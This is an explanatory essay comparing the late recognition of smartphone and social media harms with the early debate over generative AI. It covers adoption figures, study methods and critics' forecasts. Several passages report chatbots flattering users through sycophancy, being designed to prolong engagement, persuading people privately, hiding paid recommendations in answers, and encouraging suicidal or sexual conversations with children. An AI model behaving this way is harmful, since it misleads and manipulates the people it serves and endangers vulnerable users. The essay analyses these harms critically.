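# The social harms of smartphones and the harms predicted for AI: what a late reckoning implies for an early one

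## The two technologies, the four harms and how a delay is measured

A smartphone is a mobile phone that runs apps and connects to the internet. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or speech on request. Smartphones spread within a few years of 2007, but large experiments, court verdicts and laws about their social harms came much later. In the summer of 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed with US states on an $18 billion settlement and new safeguards on its platforms. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) asked in the Associated Press article *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* whether children who use AI will be protected sooner.

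The comparison needs some definitions first. People say "phones" when they mean at least three different things, and "late" can mean at least six.

### How fast each technology spread

Phones with email and a web browser were on sale before 2007, but the iPhone set the pattern for what followed. Apple (2007) announced it that January as a combined phone, music player and internet device, and began selling it in the United States on 29 June. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) tracks smartphone ownership among US adults from May 2011, when 35% owned one. The share first passed half in January 2013, at 51%, and has stood at 91% since 2024. Pew's *Teens, Social Media and Technology 2018* (2018) reports that 73% of 13- to 17-year-olds had a smartphone or access to one in 2014–15, and 95% did by the spring of 2018. Over the same period, the share of teenagers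 who were online "almost constantly" rose from 24% to 45%.

OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* reports that the share of US adults who use it rose from 18% in 2023 to 23%, 34% and then 44% in February 2026, though Pew reworded the question in the last year. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half of US adults used a chatbot of any brand by then. Huamani and Ortutay report that 64% of US teenagers use chatbots.

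The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users worldwide in May 2026 (Gulf News, *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*). OpenAI announced a billion "active users" across all its products on 31 July (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By September, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), a post on OpenAI's site, put the figure at more than a billion a week.

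Chatbots have spread faster than smartphones did. Half of US adults had a smartphone about five and a half years after the iPhone went on sale, and about half used a chatbot three and a quarter years after ChatGPT came out. The comparison somewhat favors AI, because a smartphone costs money and usually comes with a monthly bill, while a chatbot can be free and runs on a phone people already own. The chatbot figure also includes occasional users. Pew Research Center found that only 24% of US adults used a chatbot daily in February 2026.

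### The phone, the connection and the apps

The device is the phone itself, including its camera, ringtone and notifications. Mobile internet access is the connection, which not every phone has and which tablets can have too. Social media are services such as Instagram and TikTok, which people also use on computers. Facebook began as a website in 2004, three years before the iPhone.

These have grown together. The share of Americans who used social media mainly on a smartphone rather than a computer rose by 17 percentage points between 2015 and 2022, according to Gallup's *Americans Have Close but Wary Bond With Their Smartphone*. For some people the device and the connection are now almost the same thing. Pew Research Center found that 16% of US adults own a smartphone but have no broadband at home.

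Researchers can still study the phone, the connection and social media separately, but their results depend on which one changes. Someone who gives up Facebook for a month keeps the phone and the connection. A school that locks phones away takes all three from its pupils, but only during the school day. A new mobile network changes the connection for people who may have owned a phone for years. Researchers need further evidence before applying a finding about one of these to the others. Much of what people call research on phones is research on social media.

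"AI" is just as loose a word. General assistants such as ChatGPT do homework, write code and answer questions. A companion chatbot is one that people use, or that a company designs, as a friend, confidant or partner. Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period* summarizes California's legal definition as a system that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across many conversations. The definition excludes tools that serve only for customer service, research or productivity. In practice the two categories overlap, since people confide in general assistants too. Gottfried and colleagues found that about one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support and a smaller share for companionship, so harms from companionship concern a minority for now. Many people also encounter generative AI without choosing it. Six in ten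 US adults read the AI summaries above search results, and another tenth are not sure whether they do.

### Four harms and their AI counterparts

Most worries about phones concern four harms: less face-to-face contact, capture of attention, harmful social comparison, and greater exposure to manipulation. Commentators usually pair each with an AI harm. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares generative AI and social media feature by feature, which helps show where the pairs are poorly matched.

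One harm is less face-to-face contact, as when everyone at a family dinner looks at a screen. The supposed mechanism is displacement, in which time on the phone replaces time spent meeting people. A 15-year-old girl told Pew's researchers in 2018 that people find it harder to socialise in real life once they get used to not doing it in person. The AI counterpart is a chatbot's company replacing human company. But social media connect a user to other people, whereas a chatbot is itself the other party to the conversation, as Appel points out. Of the teenagers who thought social media mostly good for people their age, 40% gave keeping in touch with others as a reason, and a chatbot doesn't offer that. However, a chatbot may displace no human company if it fills an evening that someone would have spent alone anyway.

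Capture of attention happens when someone picks up a phone to check the time and puts it down twenty minutes later. Two AI harms fall in this category. One is engagement-seeking design, such as a chatbot that ends every reply with a question to keep the user talking. The other is cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool, as when a pupil reads a chatbot's summary instead of the book. Offloading has little to do with attention, since a pupil can have a chatbot write an essay in two minutes and then put the device away.

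The comparison is imperfect even for engagement, because a social media feed serves posts endlessly while a chatbot mostly waits for a request. Appel also noted in 2024 that social media companies rely on advertising, while AI companies leaned towards subscriptions. That difference has since shrunk. Friar describes free access to OpenAI's products as "supported by advertising", and advertising revenue gives a company a reason to want more of its users' time.

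Harmful social comparison happens when someone scrolls through other people's holiday photos and feels worse about their own life. The usual AI counterpart is comparison with generated images, such as faces and bodies that no living person has. People often see those images in a social media feed, so this is largely the same harm with new material. Talking to a chatbot is different because the chatbot has no life for users to compare with their own, and many chatbots tend towards sycophancy, meaning that they agree with their users and flatter them. Flattery can harm people by making them surer of bad decisions, but it raises their self-regard instead of lowering it, so studies of social comparison are a poor guide to its effects.

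Exposure to manipulation covers advertisers, propagandists and cranks who reach people through a feed tailored to each user. For example, someone lingers over one alarming post about a vaccine and sees ten more the next day. The AI counterpart is personalised persuasion, in which a chatbot learns a voter's worries in conversation and builds its case around them. This is probably the closest of the four pairings, since both influence people by adapting to each user. But a feed selects from existing messages, while a chatbot writes a new one for a single reader, in private, where nobody else can object to it.

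The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a leading critic of phones in childhood, told Huamani and Ortutay that he considers AI a bigger threat to children than social media. He worries most about cognitive offloading and attachment to chatbots, two of the harms with the least precedent in the history of phones.

### Six dates for one delay

The recognition lag is the time between a technology's wide adoption and wide acceptance that it does a given harm. Nobody announces the day on which a society accepts such a thing, so anyone who calls a harm "recognised late" has chosen two dates, often without saying which. There are six candidates:

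- Launch: June 2007 for the iPhone, November 2022 for ChatGPT.
- Adoption by half the population: January 2013 for smartphones among US adults, about February 2026 for chatbots.
- First published warning, when a critic or researcher first describes the harm in print. Warnings are cheap, and for most technologies someone has warned of nearly everything.
- First causal evidence, when a study first shows that the technology produces the harm and does not merely accompany it.
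- Majority public concern, when more than half the respondents in a representative poll say they are worried.
- Binding rule, when a law takes effect that a company cannot decline to follow.

Majority concern is hard to date from polls. In 2015, 39% of US smartphone users told Gallup that they used their phone too much, and by early 2022 58% did, but nearly two-thirds in the 2022 survey also thought the phone had made their life better. Pew Research Center's *64% of Americans say social media have a mostly negative effect* reports how US adults judged social media's effect on the country in July 2020, but their reasons were chiefly misinformation and hate, and rarely loneliness or self-image. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that the share of US adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again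 in June 2026. The question covers AI in daily life as a whole, including fears about jobs.

The wait for a binding rule is one example. Australia's minimum age for social media accounts took effect on 10 December 2025, according to *Social media age restrictions* by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Platforms face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face none, according to *Social media minimum age* by Australia's Department of Infrastructure. The rule took effect more than 18 years after the iPhone went on sale, nearly 13 years after half of US adults had a smartphone, and under five and a half years after the July 2020 poll. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a law on companion chatbots, received the governor's approval in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of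 Chatbot Legislation* counts it among the first of its kind. It took effect three years after ChatGPT's launch and nearly two and a half years after the August 2023 poll, which Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) dates to the week ending 6 August.

Lawmakers moved about six times as fast on AI if we count from launch, and a little over twice as fast if we count from majority concern. If we count from adoption by half the population, the wait for AI is slightly below zero, because the law came some weeks before the survey that found about half of adults using chatbots. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases, but the comparisons are between a national age limit and one state's rules on disclosure and safety, and they measure the delay for an app rule from the sale of a device. The choice of starting point matters in practice because a technology is easiest to change before anyone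 knows its harms and hard to change afterwards, a problem scholars call the Collingridge dilemma.

### What each kind of study can show

Suppose a survey finds that heavy phone users are lonelier than light users. Using the phone may have made them lonely, being lonely may have made them use the phone more, or something else, such as a move to a new town, may have caused both. A cross-sectional study, which measures people only once, cannot distinguish between these explanations.

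A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly to see which change comes first. If heavy phone use in March tends to precede loneliness in September, and loneliness in March does not tend to precede heavy use, the phone is more likely to be a cause. The move to a new town could still explain the pattern, because it could increase phone use at once and loneliness some months later.

Experiments deal with that problem by randomly assigning people to use the technology or not, so that with enough people the two groups are alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. Laboratory experiments last minutes or hours and are tightly controlled, but the setting is artificial. In a deactivation experiment, randomly chosen people give up a technology in their ordinary lives for a set time, often some weeks. However, participants know which group they are in and may report what they think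 the researchers hope to hear. Their friends stay online, so the experiment shows what happens when one person leaves, not when everyone does. It also cannot show the effects of a childhood without Instagram by having 30-year-olds give it up for a month.

Natural experiments can measure some of those larger effects. They compare places or people that got a technology or a rule earlier with those that got it later. If test scores rose by 3 points in school districts that banned phones this year and by 1 point in districts that will ban them next year, researchers would credit the ban with the 2-point difference. That estimate is right only if scores in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban, which nobody can observe directly.

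Company documents and trials can show what a firm knew and how a particular person was harmed, but not how common the harm is.

To compare results across different questionnaires, researchers express them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another:

effect in SD = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

Adult men's heights have an SD of roughly 7 centimetres, so 0.1 SD of height is about 7 millimetres. If answers to a life-satisfaction question on a scale from 0 to 10 have an SD of 2, 0.1 SD is a fifth of a point. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 past about four others, a change few people would notice in themselves.

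A small average effect can still matter across a population. Suppose 10% of people score badly enough on a mental health questionnaire to need help. If everyone's score worsens by 0.1 SD, the share rises to nearly 12%, or about 19,000 more people in every million. The average change would be the same if a tenth of people got worse by a full SD and everyone else stayed as they were, so the average alone can't show which happened.

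## What critics predicted, and which predictions held

Critics described the social harms of phones long before most people owned a smartphone, and one did so before anyone could buy a handheld mobile phone. The recognition lag for phones is decades long if it is measured from the first published warning. But critics also warn of many harms that never occur, so an early warning helps only if people can tell that it is a good one.

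### Six warnings, 1971 to 2017

The economist Herbert Simon supplied the idea behind most later complaints about attention. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints passages from a 1971 essay in which Simon compares information to a neighbour's rabbits. More rabbits make lettuce scarce, and more information makes attention scarce, because people use up attention taking it in. Simon concluded that a good information system should take in more than it puts out and spare its user the rest. A phone that buzzes for every email does the reverse. Still, the argument applies to any plentiful medium, including television and photocopies, and Simon didn't predict when the harm would come or how large it would be. He also expected people to cope by following rules like his father's advice never to sign anything in front of a salesman.

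B. J. Fogg, a Stanford psychologist who studied how computers change people's beliefs and behaviour, came closest to describing the smartphone itself. In *Persuasive Technology* (2003), he imagined a student with a gadget slightly smaller than a deck of cards that is her phone, information source, entertainment and organiser. She takes it almost everywhere and feels a bit lost without it. Fogg proposed that such a device could persuade through timing, because it is always at hand and can reach people when they are able to act. This is the harm of manipulation, though Fogg promoted persuasive technology more than he criticised it. He treated social comparison as a useful source of persuasive power, but also raised ethical concerns about surveillance and conditioning people with rewards.

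*Mobile devices* (Viñas, 2007) reported Fogg's forecast that within a decade phones and similar gadgets would matter more for persuasion than television. Viñas wrote in March 2007, between the iPhone's announcement and its release. Fogg's examples were hopeful, such as a service that coached people on their diet from photos of their meals. According to a statement by his Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab, the lab had made a video a year earlier warning US regulators about the political use of "persuasion profiles", which record the kinds of appeal that work on a given person. Fogg named no measure for the television forecast, so nobody can score it exactly, but his description of the phone and its owner has proved accurate.

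In *Is Google Making Us Stupid?*, the journalist Nicholas Carr (2008) wrote about the internet on any screen, not about phones. He argued that the brain adapts to the way it takes in information, so people who skim from link to link all day lose the ability to read anything long. He also argued that companies have a commercial motive to discourage slow reading, because they earn more when people click more. His evidence was his own failing concentration, similar stories from friends, and a University College London study of two research websites, whose visitors typically read a page or two of an article or book before leaving. Carr admitted that anecdotes prove little and that the long-term experiments had not yet been done. The website study doesn't fill that gap, because people who skim while looking for a reference may still read novels well. He expanded the argument into a book, *The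 Shallows*, in 2010.

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, warned in *Alone Together* (2011) that technology was displacing face-to-face contact. In a passage in AlterNet's *Alone Together* (2013), she observes that people first sent text messages when they had no time to call, but soon came to prefer texting, which let them control how much of another person they had to deal with. The book also covers robots. Turkle had watched children and old people come to believe that robots cared for them, according to WBUR's *MIT Professor Calls For Facing The True Costs Of Technology* (2011). A review in American Scientist (2011) quotes her view that people were ready to consider robots as "potential friends, confidants, and even romantic partners". Her view predates ChatGPT by more than eleven years and fairly describes how some people now use companion chatbots.

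Tristan Harris made the most detailed case about attention, and made it to people who designed the products. In 2013 he was working at Google, where he circulated a slide deck that Marsden reproduces in *Google’s Vision doc for digital wellbeing*. Harris listed five human weaknesses that designs exploit:

- People misjudge how long things take. A notification about one photo can cost them 20 minutes on Facebook.
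- Unpredictable rewards are hard to give up, so refreshing an inbox works like pulling a slot machine's lever.
- Fear of missing something important keeps people checking.
- Effortless scrolling leaves no pause in which to decide.
- Stress makes people give in to impulses.

Harris added that phones weaken relationships, so the deck covers all four harms except social comparison. It bases the slot machine comparison on an old finding about rewards but cites no study for the claim that people stop breathing when they read email. His most useful point was that a company that stops exploiting these weaknesses loses users to companies that carry on, so none of them can easily stop alone.

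Harris (2017), in *Questioning What You Do*, recalled sending the deck to about ten colleagues and finding 450 people viewing it at once the next day. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, heard about it in three meetings that day. Google did not release a "digital wellbeing" dashboard for Android phones until August 2018, five years later, and ignorance does not explain Google's delay.

When the psychologist Jean Twenge published *Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?* (2017), most American teenagers already had a smartphone, so she was explaining a change she thought had already happened. She reported that the number of teenagers who met friends nearly every day fell by more than 40% between 2000 and 2015. She proposed that phones displaced meetings, and that social media showed teenagers the parties they had missed and made them wait anxiously for likes. The number of girls who often felt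 left out rose by 48% between 2010 and 2015, and the number of boys by 27%.

Twenge's own figures complicate the first mechanism. She measures the decline in meetings from seven years before the iPhone, although she says it steepened later. She also found that teenagers who use social media more see their friends more, because sociable people do more of both. She answers that displacement affects a whole generation, since a teenager who puts down the phone finds nobody at the mall. That is plausible, but comparing heavy users with light users cannot test it. Twenge granted that unhappiness might lead teenagers to spend more time online. Within weeks, Guernsey (2017) reported in *Don't Take Away Your Teen's Phone* another psychologist's complaint that the evidence was "cherry-picked" and only correlational.

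These writers were mostly right about behaviour. People do carry their phones everywhere, prefer texting to calling, and check for messages that haven't come. Their evidence of harm consisted of observation, theory and correlations. Critics raised concerns about attention from the start, but harmful social comparison became central only with Twenge, ten years after the iPhone.

### Alarms that failed

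In 2007 the British broadcaster John Humphrys wrote in the *Daily Mail* that texters were wrecking the English language. This sounded as reasonable as other warnings about phones, since children who write "gr8" might forget how to spell "great". Clare Wood and colleagues at Coventry University tested the idea in an experiment published in 2011. They recruited 114 children aged nine and ten who had never owned a mobile phone, and gave a randomly chosen group phones that could only text, for weekends and a school holiday over ten weeks. The two groups did equally well on reading and spelling. Among the texters, those who used more abbreviations improved more, perhaps because a child has to know how a word sounds to shorten it to "gr8". A study this short and of this size could miss a small effect, but it found no sign of the severe damage Humphrys predicted.

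The fear that phones cause brain tumours had much stronger scientific backing. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the radio waves that phones emit as "possibly carcinogenic", a category for limited evidence. Much of that evidence came from asking people with tumours how they had used their phones years earlier, and people looking for a cause of their illness may overestimate their past use. In 2024 Ken Karipidis and colleagues reviewed 63 studies for the World Health Organization and found, with moderate certainty, no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, even among people who had used them for ten years or more. Brain cancer rates also stayed roughly flat while phones went from rare to universal, which would be very unlikely if phones were an important cause.

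### Orben's cycle of technology panics

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) argues that false alarms and real ones both come from a process that repeats with each new technology. She names it after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a boulder uphill forever. One of her examples is radio. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and compared them to alcoholics. Many parents today would be very happy for their children to listen to radio plays.

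The cycle has four stages:

1. *Panic creation.* A new technology takes up more of children's time while adults are already worried about something else, such as crime or depression, and people connect the two. They tend to assume that technology changes society by itself and affects everyone alike.
2. *Political outsourcing.* Politicians gain by defending children against an industry, and a gadget is an easier target than poverty or bad schools. They leave the search for answers to scientists.
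3. *Wheel reinvention.* Researchers have no shared theory left over from the last technology, so they start again with the broadest question, such as whether smartphones make children depressed. Only later do they ask which children, which uses, and whether depression comes first.
4. *No progress, new panic.* The answers arrive too slowly to guide policy. A newer technology appears, the public worries about that instead, and researchers go back to the beginning.

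In 1954, when the public was worried about juvenile delinquency, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment. Lawmakers restricted comics, but young people continued to be aggressive.

Orben expects that harmful technologies will come along and wants researchers to spot them faster, so her account is not a reason to ignore alarms about technology. She argues that an old worry fades because a new one replaces it, not because anyone has shown that the old technology was safe. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* (2023) reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young, which is another reason worries fade. They would presumably also worry less about a familiar technology that did real damage. The long list of forgotten panics is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it mixes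 fears that researchers disproved with fears that people merely dropped.

Phones also fit the fourth stage badly. In that stage, a new technology draws public concern away from the old one, but concern about phones continued after ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. Australia's age limit for social media and Meta's settlement with US states both came years later.

### Predictions for AI by analogy with social media

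Many warnings about AI draw on the example of social media. In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media* (2024), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders name five features that they think made social media harmful and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. These features reinforce one another. Advertising pays for the service, surveillance makes the adverts more persuasive, and lock-in keeps users from leaving when the service gets worse. An AI assistant that knows someone's whole life is hard to replace, especially if it feels like a friend.

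Their sharpest prediction concerns advertising inside conversations. People have learned to scroll past adverts in search results, but when a chatbot recommends a toaster, they may not know whether it did so because the toaster is good or because the manufacturer paid. OpenAI soon turned to advertising, so the commercial half of the prediction came true quickly. The harm depends on whether the company keeps adverts visibly separate from the answers.

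Napoli and Adi, in *On moving fast and breaking things . . . again*, predict a failure of government more than a particular harm. They think lawmakers governed social media badly by prizing innovation above other goals, trusting companies to regulate themselves and creating no dedicated regulator, and that they risk making the same mistakes with AI. California's early law on companion chatbots is some evidence that lawmakers have learned, but it is no substitute for the regulator Napoli and Adi have in mind.

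Harris (2024) argues in *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media* that a technology's effects follow from the incentives of the companies behind it, so nobody has to wait for the evidence. He says social media companies wanted attention to sell to advertisers, while AI companies want to be first to market and so release products before they are safe. He points to scams that use cloned voices and apps that make fake nude pictures of teenagers.

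Harris's own history suggests that incentives are harder to read than this, since he misjudged Google's while looking closely from inside the company. In the 2013 deck, he told his colleagues that Google had "fortunate incentives", because its business was to answer people's questions and let them get on with their lives. He later told the US Senate, in *Persuasive Technology & Optimizing for Engagement*, that he had failed to change Google because companies lack the right incentive to change.

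Jonathan Haidt warns about children and companion chatbots. In *What's Worrying Jonathan Haidt Now?*, Newport quotes him on chatbots that hold sexual conversations with children, give dangerous advice and encourage suicidal users through sycophancy. Newport thinks people should listen because Haidt was "so prescient" about smartphones. Even if Haidt is right about phones, that praise is generous, because he was identifying a harm that had already happened, which is a different skill from forecasting one. He began collecting studies on smartphones in 2019, when almost every American teenager already had one, and a book he co-wrote the year before had blamed overprotective adults for teenagers' worsening mental health.

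Martin Hilbert, who studies communication at the University of California, Davis, expects chatbots to become more intimate because people tell more to someone who seems close to them, and companies can use what they learn to persuade. He and five students audited 59 chatbots and found that expressions of emotion and self-disclosure had risen steeply, according to UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted*. The audit supports the trend but not the motive, since companies might train chatbots to sound warmer simply because users prefer it.

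In the most specific scenario, a young man who has little luck with dating tries an AI girlfriend, grows attached and stops looking for a human one. When he returns to dating a year or two later, real women seem distracted and hard to please by comparison, and he goes back to the AI. If enough people do this, fewer couples form and fewer children are born. A company that charges a monthly subscription has a financial incentive to keep him. The least certain part of the scenario is its assumption that he would otherwise have found someone.

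Only some of these writers say what would change their minds, but each prediction implies a test.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders: adverts in conversations will mislead users | Users recognise paid recommendations as easily as they do adverts in search results |
| Napoli and Adi: self-regulation will fail again | Companies keep costly safeguards for years without a law that forces them to |
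| Harris: the race to market will produce harmful products | Companies in the same race differ widely in how much harm their products do |
| Haidt: companion chatbots harm children | Children who get access to them fare as well over several years as similar children who don't |
| Hilbert: chatbots grow intimate in order to gather data | Chatbots that earn nothing from personal data grow just as intimate |
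| AI partners will replace human ones | Users go on to date and marry as often as similar people who never tried one |

These six warnings all rely on the same precedent, so they are not independent. If social media did less damage than the critics believe, most of the warnings lose support together. By contrast, *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) raises the possibility that some worries about AI will fade as people get used to it, as happened with portable cameras. But a worry can fade whether or not it was justified, so the tests of these predictions matter more than how worried people are.

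### The 2024 elections

Many commentators feared that AI would flood the 2024 elections with deception, and the votes held in dozens of countries that year have already tested that early prediction. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. In May 2024, Harris warned that a handful of people could now run disinformation campaigns that used to need many, and target particular voters precisely. The reasoning was that if lies became nearly free to make, there should be far more of them, and voters should end up believing more.

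Some deception of this kind did happen. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls imitating President Biden's voice and telling them not to vote in the primary. But such deception did not become widespread. In December 2024, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers had identified on its platforms around the year's major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, though, and fact-checkers do not catch everything.

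Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Producing more lies did little to increase the number of people willing to believe them.

The prediction failed, at least for that year and those tools, because critics were wrong about what limited the harm. Other forecasts may repeat this mistake if they assume that harm will greatly increase just because AI makes something easier to do. The result has little bearing on persuasion in private conversation, which fact-checkers cannot see but researchers have tested in experiments.

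### Two warnings from 2011

By the summer of 2011, a parent deciding which fears about phones to take seriously had two recent warnings to consider. In a book published that January, Turkle raised a worry about conversation, based on interviews and observations. In May, the cancer agency published its classification, in which an international panel of scientists warned of a specific disease, tumours. A sensible parent would probably have responded to the tumour warning by buying the child a headset, and then stopped worrying about phones.

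Fifteen years later, the tumour fear has little support, while Turkle's is still unresolved. A parent who heard both warnings in 2011 could not have foreseen this from the warnings themselves. The tumour fear was easier to settle because cancer registries already counted brain tumours, so researchers could check whether the numbers rose. Nobody kept a register of evenings spent with friends, or of how long people could read before reaching for a phone, and for years the closest substitute was a survey. The warnings about phones came early enough to act on, but parents and lawmakers had no good way to tell which were true.

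## Surveys of use, well-being and public worry

Governments and researchers surveyed people about how they spent their days and how they felt, including things no registry recorded, such as evenings with friends. These surveys supplied most of the early evidence on phones and much of the evidence so far on companion chatbots. A survey repeated over many years is a good way to tell when a change happened, but it seldom identifies the cause.

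### Time with friends

Since 2003, respondents to the American Time Use Survey have reported what they did over a whole day, for how long and with whom. Kannan and Veazie (2023), in *US trends in social isolation, social engagement, and companionship*, used the survey's time diaries to calculate that Americans spent 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003, 34 minutes in 2019 and 20 minutes in 2020. Of the 40 minutes lost, 26 were lost before the pandemic and 14, about a third, in its first year.

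In the *Washington Post* in 2022, the economist Bryce Ward reported that time with friends held steady at about six and a half hours a week (56 minutes a day) from 2010 to 2013, then fell to about four hours by 2019. On these figures, most of the decline before the pandemic came after half of US adults had a smartphone. That timing is consistent with smartphones displacing time with friends, but also with other changes after 2013, such as the spread of streaming television. The diaries don't link the lost minutes to a phone or an app.

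Time with friends seems to have started falling earlier among teenagers. In the school surveys that Jean Twenge used in 2017, they were already meeting friends less often before the iPhone, though the fall steepened later. Twenge (2026), in *The impact of smartphones, social media, and school laptops*, told a US Senate committee that electronic devices had displaced time with friends and sleep. She pointed out that teenagers' mental health began to worsen about eight years before the pandemic, and that clinical-level depression among them had doubled by 2019. The timing of both trends roughly fits her argument, but it doesn't establish that devices caused them, because many things rise or fall together over a decade.

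Audio recordings, unlike diaries, don't depend on memory. Valeria Pfeifer, a psychologist at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, pooled 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried a recorder that captured short sound clips through the day. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, or 28% overall. Pfeifer suspects that people now type some of what they used to say aloud. But the period starts two years before the iPhone, and an average over fourteen years can't show whether the decline sped up once people had smartphones.

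### How one group of teenagers produced two conclusions

In January 2019, reputable journals published three papers on social media and mental health. Two suggested little or no link with harm, and one suggested a substantial link. Haidt and Twenge recall in *Social Media and Mental Health* that this left many parents unsure what to believe. Two of the papers with conflicting results used data on the same British children, the Millennium Cohort, born around the start of the century.

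Kelly, Zilanawala and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, studied 10,904 of these children at the age of 14. They compared those who used social media for at least five hours a day with those who used it for one to three hours. The heavy users' depressive symptom scores were 50% higher among girls and 35% higher among boys. Heavy users also reported more online harassment, worse sleep, lower self-esteem and more dissatisfaction with their weight, and children with those problems had more depressive symptoms. These percentages compare symptom scores, not the share of children who were depressed. ISER's *Depression links with social media twice as high among girls*, a summary from a research institute at the University of Essex, reports that 12% of light users and 38% of heavy users had clinically significant symptoms.

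Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both at Oxford, combined the British data with two large American surveys, for a total of 355,358 adolescents. They concluded that digital technology explains at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, too little to justify a change of policy. They studied digital technology in general, including television and computer games.

In *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis, Orben explains the use of specification curve analysis, a method that Simonsohn and colleagues developed in 2015 to counter selective reporting. Researchers run all the defensible analyses, or a large sample of them, instead of choosing one. The British survey had 24 questions about well-being for teenagers and 25 for their parents. A researcher can average any set of the teenagers' answers, or any set of the parents', and compare the result with any of several measures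 of technology use. Orben counted about 604 million defensible ways to do the analysis, ran 20,004 of them and reported the middle result.

Both conclusions can be true of the same teenagers. Take 1,000 of them, of whom 100 are heavy users. Suppose that 10 of the heavy users are depressed, or 10%, and 45 of the other 900, or 5%. Heavy users then have exactly twice the risk. To find how much of the variation in depression heavy use explains, let *h* be the share of heavy users, *p₁* and *p₀* the rates of depression among heavy users and the rest, and *p* the rate among everyone:

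share explained = *h*(1 − *h*)(*p₁* − *p₀*)² ÷ *p*(1 − *p*)

= 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05² ÷ (0.055 × 0.945) = 0.0043

That is about 0.4%. The share is small because heavy use is a poor guide to who is depressed. Of the 100 heavy users, 90 are not depressed, and 45 of the 55 depressed teenagers are not heavy users. The Oxford team said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* that knowing a teenager's time on devices would not help the team much to predict that teenager's well-being. But if heavy use caused the extra risk, it would account for 5 of the 55 cases, which would amount to a lot of depressed people in a country with millions of teenagers.

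The Institute for Family Studies' *Six facts about screens and teen mental health* gives a medical example of the same point. In the Salk polio vaccine trials, vaccination had a correlation of only 0.01 with whether a child caught polio, although unvaccinated children were more than three times as likely to catch it. The correlation was low because polio was rare, so nearly all the unvaccinated children escaped it too.

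The arithmetic explains only part of the disagreement. Depression is far more common than polio, and the gap between 12% and 38% is much wider than a doubling. If a tenth of teenagers were heavy users and the rest resembled the light users, that gap would explain nearly 5% of the variation, more than ten times the Oxford figure. Most of the remaining difference comes from what the two teams counted. The table gives Orben's results for the British data, which show how much each choice matters. A value of −0.05 would mean that teenagers one SD above average in technology use are 0.05 SD below average in well-being.

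| Analyses of the British data | Middle result |
|---|---|
| All 20,004 | −0.032 |
| Only hours of social media | −0.056 |
| Only teenagers' own answers about well-being | −0.046 |
| Only parents' answers about well-being | about 0 |
| No adjustment for family background and similar factors | −0.068 |
| With that adjustment | −0.005 |

Parents' answers about their own child's well-being showed almost no connection with technology use, while teenagers' answers did show one. Twenge, in *But aren't the links between social media use and depression small*, complains that 8 of the 11 well-being scales in the Oxford work came from parents. About half of the 20,004 analyses used parents' answers, which is still a large share if parents often fail to notice that a 14-year-old is miserable.

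The adjustment is harder to judge. It nearly eliminates the association, which suggests that family circumstances explain most of the association. But Orben also adjusted for how close teenagers were to their parents and how much they disliked school. If social media weakens that closeness or increases that dislike, adjusting for them hides part of the harm.

Orben and Przybylski also compared technology use with other parts of teenagers' lives. Scientific American reported that, in one of the American surveys, the negative association with well-being was 4.3 times as strong for bullying as for technology use, and 2.7 times as strong for smoking marijuana. These comparisons are useful for deciding what to worry about first, but less useful to the parent of a girl who spends six hours a day on Instagram, because they cover all kinds of technology and teenagers with all kinds of habits.

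Neither team could tell whether heavy use or unhappiness came first, because both compared teenagers at a single point in time. Unhappiness may well lead to heavier use. In *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions*, Fassi, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) used clinical assessments of 3,340 British adolescents and found that those with a mental health condition spent more time on social media than those without.

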